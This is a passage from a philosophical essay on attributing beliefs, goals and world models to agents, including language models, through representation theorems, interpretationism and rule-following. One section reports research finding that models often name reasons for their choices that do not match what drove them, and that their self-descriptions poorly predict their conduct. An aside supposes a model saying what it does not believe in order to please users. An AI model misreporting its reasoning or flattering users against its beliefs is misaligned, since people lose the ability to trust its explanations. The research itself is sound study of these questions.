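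For tickets with more than one prize, the second description needs a further rule. The usual one, from rank-dependent utility theory, starts with the sum that the agent is sure to get and then adds each possible improvement, weighted by the squared chance of getting at least that much. The three descriptions then give these highest prices:

| Ticket | Credence 0.25 in each side | Credence 0.5, chances squared | Credence 0.5, square root of money |
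|---|---|---|---|
| 10 if heads, nothing if tails | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 if heads, nothing if tails | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 if heads, 10 if tails | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 if heads, 1 if tails | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

No ticket with a single prize, whatever its size, can separate the second description from the third. A prize *x* with chance *p* is worth *p*²*x* on the second and (*p*√*x*)² on the third, which is the same amount. A ticket that pays 10 either way sets the first description apart, because on that description the agent would swap a certain 10 for 5. The mixed ticket in the last row separates all three.

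So some further choices count against some descriptions, but the first description is easy to repair. The first agent could have credence 0.25 in heads, 0.25 in tails and 1 in "heads or tails", and could also start from the sum it is sure to get. If it has credence *p*² wherever the second agent has credence *p*, it uses its credences exactly as the second agent uses its squared credences. The two will then agree about every possible ticket, although the first has strange credences and the second has ordinary credences and dislikes risk. Elliott proves in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* that this holds generally in rank-dependent theory, because preferences there depend only on the combination of credence and attitude to risk.

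Obeying Savage's axioms doesn't remove the ambiguity either. The third agent maximizes expected utility, but its choices also fit credence 0.8 in heads and 0.2 in tails, if a sum *x* has utility 0.625√*x* after heads and 2.5√*x* after tails. Credence times utility is still 0.5√*x* in both cases, so both descriptions predict the same choices between bets on the coin. Excluding such descriptions requires assuming that money is worth the same however the coin lands. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 1990) showed that the "unique" probability in theorems like Savage's is relative to a choice of which outcomes count as constant. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen, and an agent's choices fit credence 0.5 in each rate if a dollar has the same value at both. If a yen has the same value at both instead, the same choices fit credence 2/3 in the first rate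 and 1/3 in the second.

### Whether the credences are real

In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), Zynda pointed out a gap of this kind. For any probability function P, we can define new credences *b* = 9P + 1, which run from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. If P(rain) is 0.3, the new credence in rain is 3.7 and in no rain 7.3, so the new credences break the laws of probability. Suppose an agent with these credences evaluates an act by multiplying each utility by *b*, subtracting the utility once, and adding up the results. Since *b* × *u* − *u* = 9P × *u*, this rule ranks all acts just as expected utility does. Preferences that fit a probability function are therefore not enough to show that an agent has probabilistic credences.

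One response is to treat as real only what the rival representations share. Zynda took this to be the order of the credences, for example that rain is less likely than no rain. Stefánsson (2016) defends a similar view, that comparative beliefs are psychologically real but numerical degrees are not. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that the order leaves out too much. People hardly need to think before staking a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they may take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the first two credences are much further apart than the second two, which an order alone can't represent.

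Elliott's better answer to Zynda is that P and *b* are two notations for the same credences. We usually add lengths, so two one-metre planks laid end to end measure two metres. We could instead write each length as a power of 10 and multiply, if we rewrote every physical law that mentions length to match. Only the notation would change. Similarly, *b* comes with a matching rule for choosing, and the translation works for all credences and utilities at once. No such translation covers the agent with credence 0.8 in heads, because its utilities depend on how the coin lands and the original agent's do not. Elliott concludes that these two agents differ psychologically although they choose alike. This answer defends numerical credences against Zynda's example, but it means that choices alone don't determine what they are.

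Meacham and Weisberg make the same point with a story. Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, but he still prefers the plan that will keep her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old credences.

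A defender might reply that the story is impossible, because nothing could make those credences Moriarty's if all of Holmes's preferences stayed the same. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumes the link between credence and preference that needed defending. They think beliefs are tied to emotion, perception and memory as well as to choice. For example, Holmes might be astonished to find Adler unharmed. These ties are a good reason not to base the content of beliefs on choices alone, but a foundationalist can accept them and add rules about surprise to the rules about action.

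Representation Accuracy is the claim that if an agent's preferences fit expected utility with a unique P and *u*, these are the agent's actual credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it is either unsupported or uninteresting. Real people often break the axioms. Many would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Other theories, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict human choices better than expected utility theory does. If the claim covers only perfectly consistent agents, there is no evidence for it, because no such agent has been observed. If it is a definition of "credence", then most people have no credences, and the few who do maximize expected utility automatically, so advising them to do it would be pointless.

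David Christensen tried to replace the definition with a norm: someone more confident of B than of A *ought* to prefer a prize that depends on B to the same prize depending on A. Meacham and Weisberg answer that many non-probabilistic credences satisfy this norm equally well. One example is 1/(1 − P) − 2, for a probability P below 1, which ranks events in the same order as P but assigns −1 to the impossible and 0 to a fair coin's landing heads. Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) works in the opposite direction, starting with credences justified by their accuracy, as in Joyce's argument, and deriving from them how people should choose. This avoids the gap between preferences and credences, but only because it takes the credences and their contents as given.

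The objections are stronger against the claim that theorems like Savage's reveal what people believe than against a more modest use of the theorems. An engineer who already knows an agent's utilities, and that it maximizes expected utility, can compute its credences from its choices. But it is hard to find out the utilities without already knowing the credences.

### Goals and the way an agent pursues them

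The same difficulty arises in learning an agent's values from its behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split an agent into a reward function, which scores what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. Someone who always carries an umbrella in the rain might want to stay dry and plan well, or might want to get wet and pick the worst means every time.

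Even if an observer knows exactly what an agent would do in every situation, any reward function is compatible with that behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward function into the same behaviour. Whatever a helper then does on the agent's behalf, there is a possible reward function on which it does at least half as badly as the worst case.

When too many hypotheses fit the data, scientists commonly prefer simple ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a hypothesis. This measure favours some absurd accounts of an agent's behaviour. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the observed behaviour. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else with a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Both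 need a program only slightly longer than one that produces the behaviour itself, which every correct account has to reproduce. Any sensible account also has a counterpart with the reward's sign reversed and a planner that reverses it back. The two reversals add very little to the program, so the counterpart is about as simple as the original.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is much more complicated than these. It would have to specify, for example, how much thinking of the last digits of their social security number changes what a person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is weaker for wine. They acknowledge that this part of their case is informal, but the argument about the reversed sign doesn't depend on it.

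People often agree about what others want and what mistakes they make. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observation alone. A foundationalist makes a similar claim about belief. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns only behaviour, so evidence about a system's inner workings might rule out some of the rival accounts. But someone would still have to say which inner quantity was the goal and whether the system was seeking or avoiding it.

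### World models in competent agents

Two more recent theorems fix the agent's goal and recover its world model, meaning a set of probabilities for what happens in the environment. The term is also used more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists uses ranging from video generators to learned simulators, and adds that even a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, can count as implicitly containing a world model.

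Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision based on what it observes. The environment consists of finitely many variables connected by cause and effect. The agent's decision doesn't influence them, just as a forecast doesn't influence the weather, but the best decision depends on their probabilities. Richens and Everitt assume that outsiders can interfere with any of the variables, possibly at random, and that the agent still decides optimally after each change. For almost all such environments, anyone who knows the utility function and the agent's decisions under every change can reconstruct the causal structure and the probabilities of the variables that affect utility.

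The method is to find the point at which the agent's decision changes. In a simplified, made-up example for the weather station, a correct decision about whether to issue an umbrella warning is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, so warning is best when the chance of rain is above 0.5. The agent's readings stay fixed, and the chance of rain given those readings is an unknown *q*. An experimenter makes it rain with probability λ and otherwise leaves the weather alone, so the total chance of rain is λ + (1 − λ)*q*. If the agent starts to issue warnings when λ passes 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8*q* = 0.5, and *q* is 0.375. Repeating this with other variables shows which variables affect which others.

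The agent need not be perfect. If its expected utility falls slightly short of the maximum, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, though weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the world. They were answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation because the world is its own best model. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and its transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. Each goal it receives is a sequence of up to *n* steps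 or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

To extract the model, Richens and colleagues give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and watch which way it goes. Suppose a robot's push opens a certain door with an unknown probability. The goal is to push 100 times and have the door open *either* at most *k* times *or* more than *k* times, and the robot must show by its first action which it is attempting. A competent robot picks the likelier alternative. If it attempts "more than 29" when *k* is 29, but "at most 30" when *k* is 30, the probability is about 0.3. From many such choices, an algorithm recovers the probability P that any given action in any given state leads to any other state, with an error of at most

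√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

When P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and about 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. So even an agent that fails often must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare transitions are an exception, because a small absolute error may still be large relative to a tiny probability. In experiments, the algorithm recovered accurate models even from agents that fell well short of the required competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, a 2026 paper, extends the result beyond fully observed environments.

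Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about its next step, by contrast, need not encode anything about the probabilities except that they lie between 0 and 1, even if it is a perfect agent. It only has to know which action is best, not how much better it is than the others.

These theorems don't assume Savage's axioms, and Richens and colleagues stress that the theorems assume only that the agent is competent, not that it is rational. But assuming competence at a *given* goal has much of the same effect, because it excludes an agent that wants the opposite of that goal and plans perversely, the kind of case Armstrong and Mindermann could not exclude. Richens and colleagues describe their theorem as completing a triangle. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal, earlier methods derive a goal from behaviour and a world model, and their theorem derives a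 world model from behaviour and a goal.

Showing that an agent has beliefs also takes more than showing that it encodes a model. The theorem shows that the agent's choices, taken together, contain the information in the model. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would contain the same information, yet have no internal state that represented the door's probability of opening. Real networks are far too small to store such a table, so the theorem makes it more plausible that they have states representing such probabilities, but it doesn't identify those states.

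The theorems also don't settle which event a probability is about. In the warnings example, 0.375 is the probability of rain because the experimenter assumes that warnings are good when it rains. Suppose the network's utility depends instead on whether the record-keeper writes "rain", and the record-keeper always does so when it rains. The network would switch at the same point, but 0.375 would be the probability that the record-keeper writes "rain". The experimenter could try to separate the two by announcing that the record-keeper will write "dry" whatever happens. If the network then stopped issuing warnings, the obvious explanation would be that it is a competent agent whose utility depends on the record, but this assumes that the network understood the announcement.

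## Beliefs as the best interpretation of a system's behaviour

An experimenter who decides that the network understood the announcement about the record-keeper is interpreting the network's behaviour. Many combinations of beliefs and goals would explain why the warnings stopped, and the experimenter picks the one that makes the network look sensible. We interpret people in the same way. If a man pats his pockets at his front door, we suppose that he wants to get in and thinks he has his key, although he might be doing it only because he enjoys it.

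Interpretationism is the view that a system has whatever beliefs the best rationalizing interpretation attributes to it. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, places it in a tradition that includes Ramsey, Donald Davidson and David Lewis. On this view, having beliefs consists in being open to such an interpretation, so an interpreter who assumes that a system is roughly rational isn't guessing at a hidden fact.

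### Davidson, Lewis and Dennett

In 1973 Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary or a translator. He called this radical interpretation. It is difficult because what people say depends on both what their words mean and what they believe. Suppose the speaker looks at a clear sky and utters the sentence that the interpreter had taken to mean "it is raining". Either the speaker has a false belief or the interpreter has the wrong translation. Ramsey faced a similar problem with bets, because the price a person will pay for a bet depends on both their credences and their utilities.

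Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter takes the speaker to be mostly right and mostly consistent, by the interpreter's own standards. If a speaker seems to believe that "umbrellas" grow on trees, taste sweet and go well in pies, then the speaker probably uses the word "umbrellas" to mean apples. A speaker can have a few false beliefs about umbrellas, but someone who was wrong about nearly everything to do with them would have no beliefs about umbrellas at all.

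Lewis restated the problem in 1974 with a man called Karl. We know every physical fact about Karl that we could use, but nothing about his mind, and we have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Under Lewis's version of charity, we attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable given the life he has had. Chalmers points out that Davidson's interpreter may use only behaviour, while Lewis's may also use facts about what is inside Karl's head. Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out this task in real life. Chalmers thinks it is more realistic for neural networks, since their developers have a nearly complete record of the weights and activity.

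Daniel Dennett turned interpretation into a method of prediction, which he called the intentional stance. DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes Dennett's account of the steps. The predictor first treats the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and what it ought to want. Finally, the predictor expects the system to do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Someone playing a chess computer uses this method when they expect it to take an undefended queen, and they can do so without knowing anything about its program.

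### Fixed norms and loose fit

Interpretationism has something in common with both camps. Like a foundationalist, an interpretationist relies on fixed norms: beliefs should respond to evidence, contradictions are faults, and people should do what they think will get them what they want. But interpreters use these norms to choose between interpretations, and a thinker can violate any one of them and still have beliefs. Savage's theorem applies only to agents who satisfy every axiom, whereas an interpretation only has to fit well enough, and better than its rivals. A shopper who drives across town to save $10 on groceries but not to save $10 on a computer still has beliefs about prices, and a logician who rejects modus ponens still has beliefs.

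The looser standard also avoids the need for a rule for every concept. In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) says he has no general account of which inferences make a concept the concept *cat* or *carburettor*, and doesn't need one. The interpreter considers all of a person's dispositions together and looks for the assignment of contents that makes the whole most rational. This will single out a short list of inferences for some concepts, such as *and*, but not for most.

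Interpretationists, like defenders of practice-based accounts, think that no single state or inference has its content in isolation, and that further behaviour can overturn any interpretation. But for interpretationists, nothing the system does can change the standard for a good interpretation.

An interpreter seems to need such a standard. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, gives the example of Sally, a prehistoric woman who dodges a rock thrown by an enemy. She presumably believed that the rock was coming towards her and wanted it to miss. But her movement would make equally good sense, and her attitudes would be just as consistent, if she believed that the rock was flying away, wanted it to hit her, and thought that stepping aside would magically reverse its direction. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed rewards raised the same problem for goals. The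 machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder concludes that attributing beliefs is useful only relative to some account of what a rational agent would believe.

### The permutation argument

Even a charitable interpreter with perfect evidence faces a further problem. Suppose that Karl has thoughts about three cities, and compare two readings of his words:

| Karl's word | Ordinary reading | Twisted reading |
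|---|---|---|
| "London" | London | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Rome |
| "Rome" | Rome | London |
| "rainy" | applies to a city when rain is falling there | applies to Paris when rain is falling in London, to Rome when it is falling in Paris, and to London when it is falling in Rome |

On the twisted reading, Karl's sentence "London is rainy" means that Paris has a strange property that it has exactly when it is raining in London. So the sentence is true in the same circumstances on both readings. "Some city is rainy" also keeps its truth condition, because at least one city has the strange property exactly when it is raining in at least one of the three. The same method works for relations such as "colder than", and for any number of objects, as long as the twist in the predicates cancels the twist in the names.

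Charity gives no reason to prefer one of these readings over the other, since they make exactly the same sentences true. Karl's behaviour doesn't either. If he packs an umbrella for London, both readings give him a belief that is true just when it is raining there. Davidson accepted this result and held that there is no further fact about which objects a speaker's words refer to. The result hardly matters to someone who identifies a belief's content with the set of possible worlds in which it is true, but most people would say that Karl is thinking about London, not Paris.

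A related deviant reading, which Williams calls a bubble interpretation, does change truth conditions. On this reading, Sally's spatial concepts match ours within some distance of her but stand for different relations beyond it. The bubble can be as large as we like, perhaps large enough to contain everywhere she and her ancestors have ever been. Her thoughts about places outside it then have abnormal truth conditions, although nothing she has ever done reveals this.

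### Natural properties and good reasons

Lewis replied to arguments like these that some properties are more natural than others. Things that share a natural property, such as mass or electric charge, resemble each other, while things that share the twisted "rainy" property may have nothing else in common. On Lewis's account, the correct interpretation must both fit the evidence and, as far as possible, assign natural properties to the person's words. He measured naturalness roughly by the length of a property's definition in terms of fundamental physics. Any definition of the twisted property has to define rain and then add a list of cities, so it is longer than the definition of rain, and Lewis's account favours the ordinary interpretation.

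This excludes the twisted reading, but the measure has an awkward consequence for the weather station. Air pressure has a shorter physical definition than rain, and a much shorter one than a record-keeper's writing "rain". If naturalness decides among the three candidates, R means that the pressure is falling, whatever the station uses R for.

In *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams (2021) gives norms of rationality a larger role. His account has three layers. The first covers perception, whose states represent whatever they have the function of responding to, as the metal strip in a thermostat represents the temperature of the room. The second covers belief and desire, where the correct interpretation is the one that makes the person most rational, given what they perceive and are disposed to do. The third covers language, which gets its meaning from conventions for expressing beliefs.

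"Rational" here means more than consistent. Structural rationality requires a person's beliefs and desires to fit together, and Sally's do even on the interpretation that she wants a rock to hit her. Substantive rationality also requires her to have good reasons for those beliefs and desires. The ordinary interpretation makes her more rational because she has every reason to believe that the rock is coming towards her and no reason to want a head injury.

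Williams answers the permutation argument in the same way. Suppose Sally sees several red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do. On the ordinary reading, she has proposed a reasonable explanation of what she saw, whereas on a twisted reading she has generalized about a property that explains nothing, which is worse reasoning. Natural properties matter because people have reason to use them in explanations, so Williams doesn't have to add them as a separate requirement.

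Imogen Dickie objects that in some possible worlds ordinary properties explain nothing either. Suppose a demon has been hitting the balls upwards on a whim, and their colour had nothing to do with it. It is then unclear why it would be more rational for Sally to think about redness than about some twisted property. Williams replies that Sally reasoned well from misleading evidence. In his sense, a good explanation must be simple, predict the data and use properties of the right kind, but it needn't be true. This seems right about Sally, but it means that some properties are fit for use in explanations even in worlds where they explain nothing.

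Williams takes facts about what is reasonable as basic, alongside the physical facts. This creates a particular difficulty for artificial systems. We know that Sally has reason to avoid pain, but we have no comparable list of what a forecasting network has reason to want. Without one, we can't use substantive rationality to determine whether the network cares about rain or about the log. Williams acknowledges that interpreting an alien mind would require an account of alien rationality, which nobody has yet.

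### Whether language models act on what they represent

Language models are easier to interpret than R because they produce a lot of behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) split the question of whether language models have beliefs and desires into whether the models represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act.

They are confident about the first part. They take five conditions from different theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The conditions are that the internal states carry information about the world, affect the output, take part in recognizable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes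 could read the contents of each square from the model's activity with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered that activity to indicate a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. The researchers also left a quarter of the possible openings out of its training, and the model still did well on games that began with them.

For an interpretationist, such findings matter only indirectly, because what a system believes depends on what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the objection that a language model only produces text by arguing that a person who could act only through text would still have beliefs. They also point to coding agents, which break a task into steps, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a bug is in a certain file and wants the tests to pass.

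Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as means to a single goal. One possible response is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goal, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Another is that the answers may all serve a single goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second response needs independent support, because without it almost any contradiction could be explained as a lie. They conclude that the evidence on action is still inconclusive and call for measurements of how stable models' behaviour is.

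### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide measurements of this sort. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient is ill, that one number should explain its answers to many different questions about the patient. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
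- In the party game Werewolf, the model read the transcript of a game from the viewpoint of an innocent player, and the unknown was whether a certain other player was secretly a werewolf.
- In the scientific cases, the model read a description of a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

For each case they used 16 prompts. In one they asked the model for a probability as a number, and in two they asked it to choose a likelihood from five categories. The other 13 required a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain question, and the other 12 presented four decision problems in three framings each. For example, one prompt had an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and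 lost 1 point if not. With probability *p* of disease, this bet gains 4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 0.2. In a third prompt, missing a sick patient was described as four times as bad as screening a healthy one, which gives the same cut-off.

Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number *z* between 0 and 1 for each case that would account for all 16 answers. They note that a single number could encode any behaviour if nothing restricted how the answers depend on it. For example, *z* = 0.1011 could stand for the answers yes, no, yes, yes to four questions, with the response function for each question looking up the corresponding digit. Some value of *z* would then fit any set of answers, even random ones, so a good fit would be no evidence of belief.

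They therefore required monotonicity: a higher *z* must always make the answer that suits a higher probability more likely. This excludes the code. Going from 0.0111 to 0.1000 increases *z*, but it changes three of the four answers from yes to no. For decisions, their formula was

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of *z*, with β greater than 0,

where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each question has its own α and β. Together they determine a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β determines how sharply its answers change there. Suppose that the threshold is 0.2 and *z* is 0.5. The model then says yes with probability 0.8 if β is 1, and with probability of about 0.98 if β is 3.

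After fitting the formulas to one set of cases, Smolin and Wilder inferred *z* for new cases from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. They predicted decisions from the stated probabilities and likelihoods, and vice versa. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly (a concordance index of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower, and their answers depended on *z* only weakly and noisily. Using more flexible curves, or two hidden numbers instead of one, made almost no difference to the predictions.

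Smolin and Wilder also ran a harder test, predicting kinds of answers that the formulas had never been fitted to. They fitted the formulas on two framings and predicted the third, then did the same with domains, and then with both at once. For the best models, the predictions still ranked answers almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, but for weaker models they became considerably less accurate. Weaker models also showed framing effects. For instance, they often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

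This is good evidence that strong models behave as if they had degrees of belief, at least about yes-or-no questions of this kind, but it doesn't fix the truth conditions of those beliefs. Calling *z* a credence that the patient has kidney disease relies on reading the prompts as ordinary English. A model that tracked whether a doctor would *write* "kidney disease" in the patient's notes would probably give nearly the same 16 answers, much as R would behave the same way whether it meant rain or the record-keeper's log. Smolin and Wilder also tied the scale of *z* to the probabilities the model stated, so the scale depends on more than the model's choices. Their framework leaves open whether *z* corresponds to anything inside the model.

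### What models say about their own choices

In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, a model's stated probability was a good measure of its inferred belief. For the best models, that probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers together. Models seem to be less reliable when they report the reasons for their choices.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had models choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, rated low, medium or high, and neither option was better on all of them. The model also had to name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used 400 such problems per theme to estimate how much weight each model gave to each attribute, and tested the estimates on 100 new problems.

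In a made-up example, the estimated weights are 1.2 for safety, 0.9 for efficacy and 0.5 for durability. Drug A is one level safer, while drug B is two levels more effective and one level more durable. Safety therefore adds 1.2 in favour of A, while efficacy adds 1.8 and durability 0.5 in favour of B. These weights predict that the model will choose B, mainly because of efficacy. If the model chooses B but names durability as the main reason, its report doesn't match the estimated weights.

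Averaged over themes and models, the estimates predicted 80.4% of choices, but the models named the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Mismatches were more common when the two largest contributions were close together (42.0% of cases) than when they were far apart (11.0%). But when the inferred driver and the named attribute differed, the inferred driver had more effect on the choice. In 314 such cases, removing the information about the inferred driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the named attribute.

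Freedman and Toni conclude that models have at most "superficial beliefs", stable local tendencies that they can only partly put into words. They take the term "superficial" from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who holds that belief depends on patterns in outward behaviour, not on what a system is made of. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap for personality traits. Across 25 models, a model's agreement with statements about how it tends to behave poorly predicted how it acted in matching scenarios.

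These results don't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, because a probability of kidney disease is a claim about a patient, whereas "safety mattered most" is a claim about the model itself. People often misjudge the reasons for their choices too, but we don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the options. So the mismatch is a reason to distrust models' explanations of their choices, but only weak evidence that models lack beliefs.

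### Whether the view attributes beliefs too freely

DeVita objects that interpretationism attributes beliefs to far too many things. A robot vacuum's movements make sense if it wants a clean floor and thinks there is dust under the sofa, but DeVita argues that this explanation doesn't describe anything real. Words like "believe" suggest that a machine has the same kind of psychology as a living thing. Chalmers has proposed saying only that language models have "quasi-beliefs", which play some of the explanatory roles of beliefs and may or may not be genuine beliefs. DeVita finds such explanations hollow and would rather describe a model in neutral terms, as a system that takes a query, draws on a store of information and returns an output with a degree of certainty.

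Part of this objection assumes that "belief" stands for a particular kind of brain state, which interpretationists deny. The robot vacuum is still a problem for them. Dennett discussed an even simpler case, a lectern described as wanting to stay where it is and believing that it is already there. This description predicts the lectern's behaviour perfectly, but we could have predicted the same behaviour without it. By this test R hardly has beliefs either, since "the station sends a warning when R passes the threshold" predicts every warning. The strong language models do better on this test. Smolin and Wilder treated *z* as a belief and could then predict answers to kinds of questions on which they had fitted nothing. No equally short description of the models' workings is known to allow the same predictions.

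However, usefulness for prediction isn't enough. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that responds to everything exactly as some person would, but does so by looking up each response in a huge table. The intentional stance would predict Blockhead's behaviour just as well as it predicts the person's. Williams thinks such a machine would be no more intelligent than a toaster. He therefore required, at first, that each belief correspond to a separate inner state with its own role between perception and action, and Blockhead has no such states.

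Pautz replied that this excludes too much. We can imagine a woman who has conscious experiences and acts on them, but whose brain is a neural network in which no separate state corresponds to each belief. She would surely have beliefs. Williams accepted the point and revised his account. The interpreter now starts by finding out how the system is organized inside, for example whether it works with something like sentences or something like maps. The correct interpretation is then the most rational one among those suited to that kind of organization. This seems an improvement, but it means that behaviour alone no longer settles what a system believes, since two systems that behave identically can have different beliefs, or one can have none.

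### Which entity holds the belief

To interpret a system's behaviour, we have to decide what counts as the system. For a language model, Wilder lists several candidates: the trained model itself, the model with particular instructions, or the model with the whole conversation so far. A persona, a character the model plays, might also have its own beliefs. Suppose a user asks a model to play a medieval sailor, and the sailor insists that the sea ends at a cliff. We could say that the sailor believes this, or that the model believes the Earth is round and is acting a part. If the model still gives correct flight times when the user interrupts the game to ask about a trip, the second description predicts more of its behaviour.

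Smolin and Wilder compared models with individual conversations, using two of their models and 30 cases from each domain. For each case, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the question, without asking for a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. In a related test, answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped predict decisions that followed another, but answers that followed the same piece as the decisions usually predicted them better.

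This suggests that both the model and the individual conversation matter. Training starts every conversation with similar beliefs, which then diverge through the reasoning in each one. Much the same would probably happen if a person could think through a question five times without remembering the earlier attempts. An interpretationist can therefore attribute some beliefs to the model and others to a single conversation, depending on which attribution predicts more.

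Choosing the holder of the beliefs by whatever fits best is risky, because an interpreter can always remove a model's contradictions by assigning the conflicting answers to different holders. Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each conversation is a separate agent carries this risk. But Smolin and Wilder asked their 16 questions about each case separately, and the strongest models' answers still fitted a single degree of belief. For those models, at least, dividing the answers among 16 believers would only make them harder to predict.

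## Why neither a rule nor a regularity sets its own standard of correctness

Suppose one degree of belief accounts for a model's sixteen answers about a patient. It also leads us to expect a certain answer to a seventeenth question. If the model gives a different answer, it may have made a mistake, or it may have believed something else all along. To decide which, we need to know what its earlier beliefs required in the new case, and this can't just be whatever the model says. Ludwig Wittgenstein showed how hard it is to find such a requirement even for a rule as simple as "add 2".

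In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein describes a pupil learning to write out series of numbers. Told to "add 2", the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, without mistakes up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. Perhaps he took the order as we would take "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000 and 6 up to 3000". Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits that order as well as it fits the teacher's. The teacher can insist that he meant 1002 to follow 1000, but he had probably never thought about that step. If meaning a step required thinking of it, he would have had to think of infinitely many.

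### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed this into a general argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

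All her past answers fit this function too, since it gives the ordinary sum for every pair of numbers she has ever added.

In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125, and asks what made her word "plus" stand for the sum. He isn't questioning her arithmetic or her memory. Any fact about her behaviour or her mind will do, as long as it makes it true that she meant plus and not quus, and shows why she *ought* to answer 125. The question is about truth conditions, because if she means quus by "plus", then "68 plus 57 is 125" is false when she says it, however well she can add.

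It doesn't matter much that the sum is new to her. Even if she had answered 125 to the same question yesterday, her answers would still fit a function that gives 125 until tonight and 5 from tomorrow.

### Further rules and simpler functions

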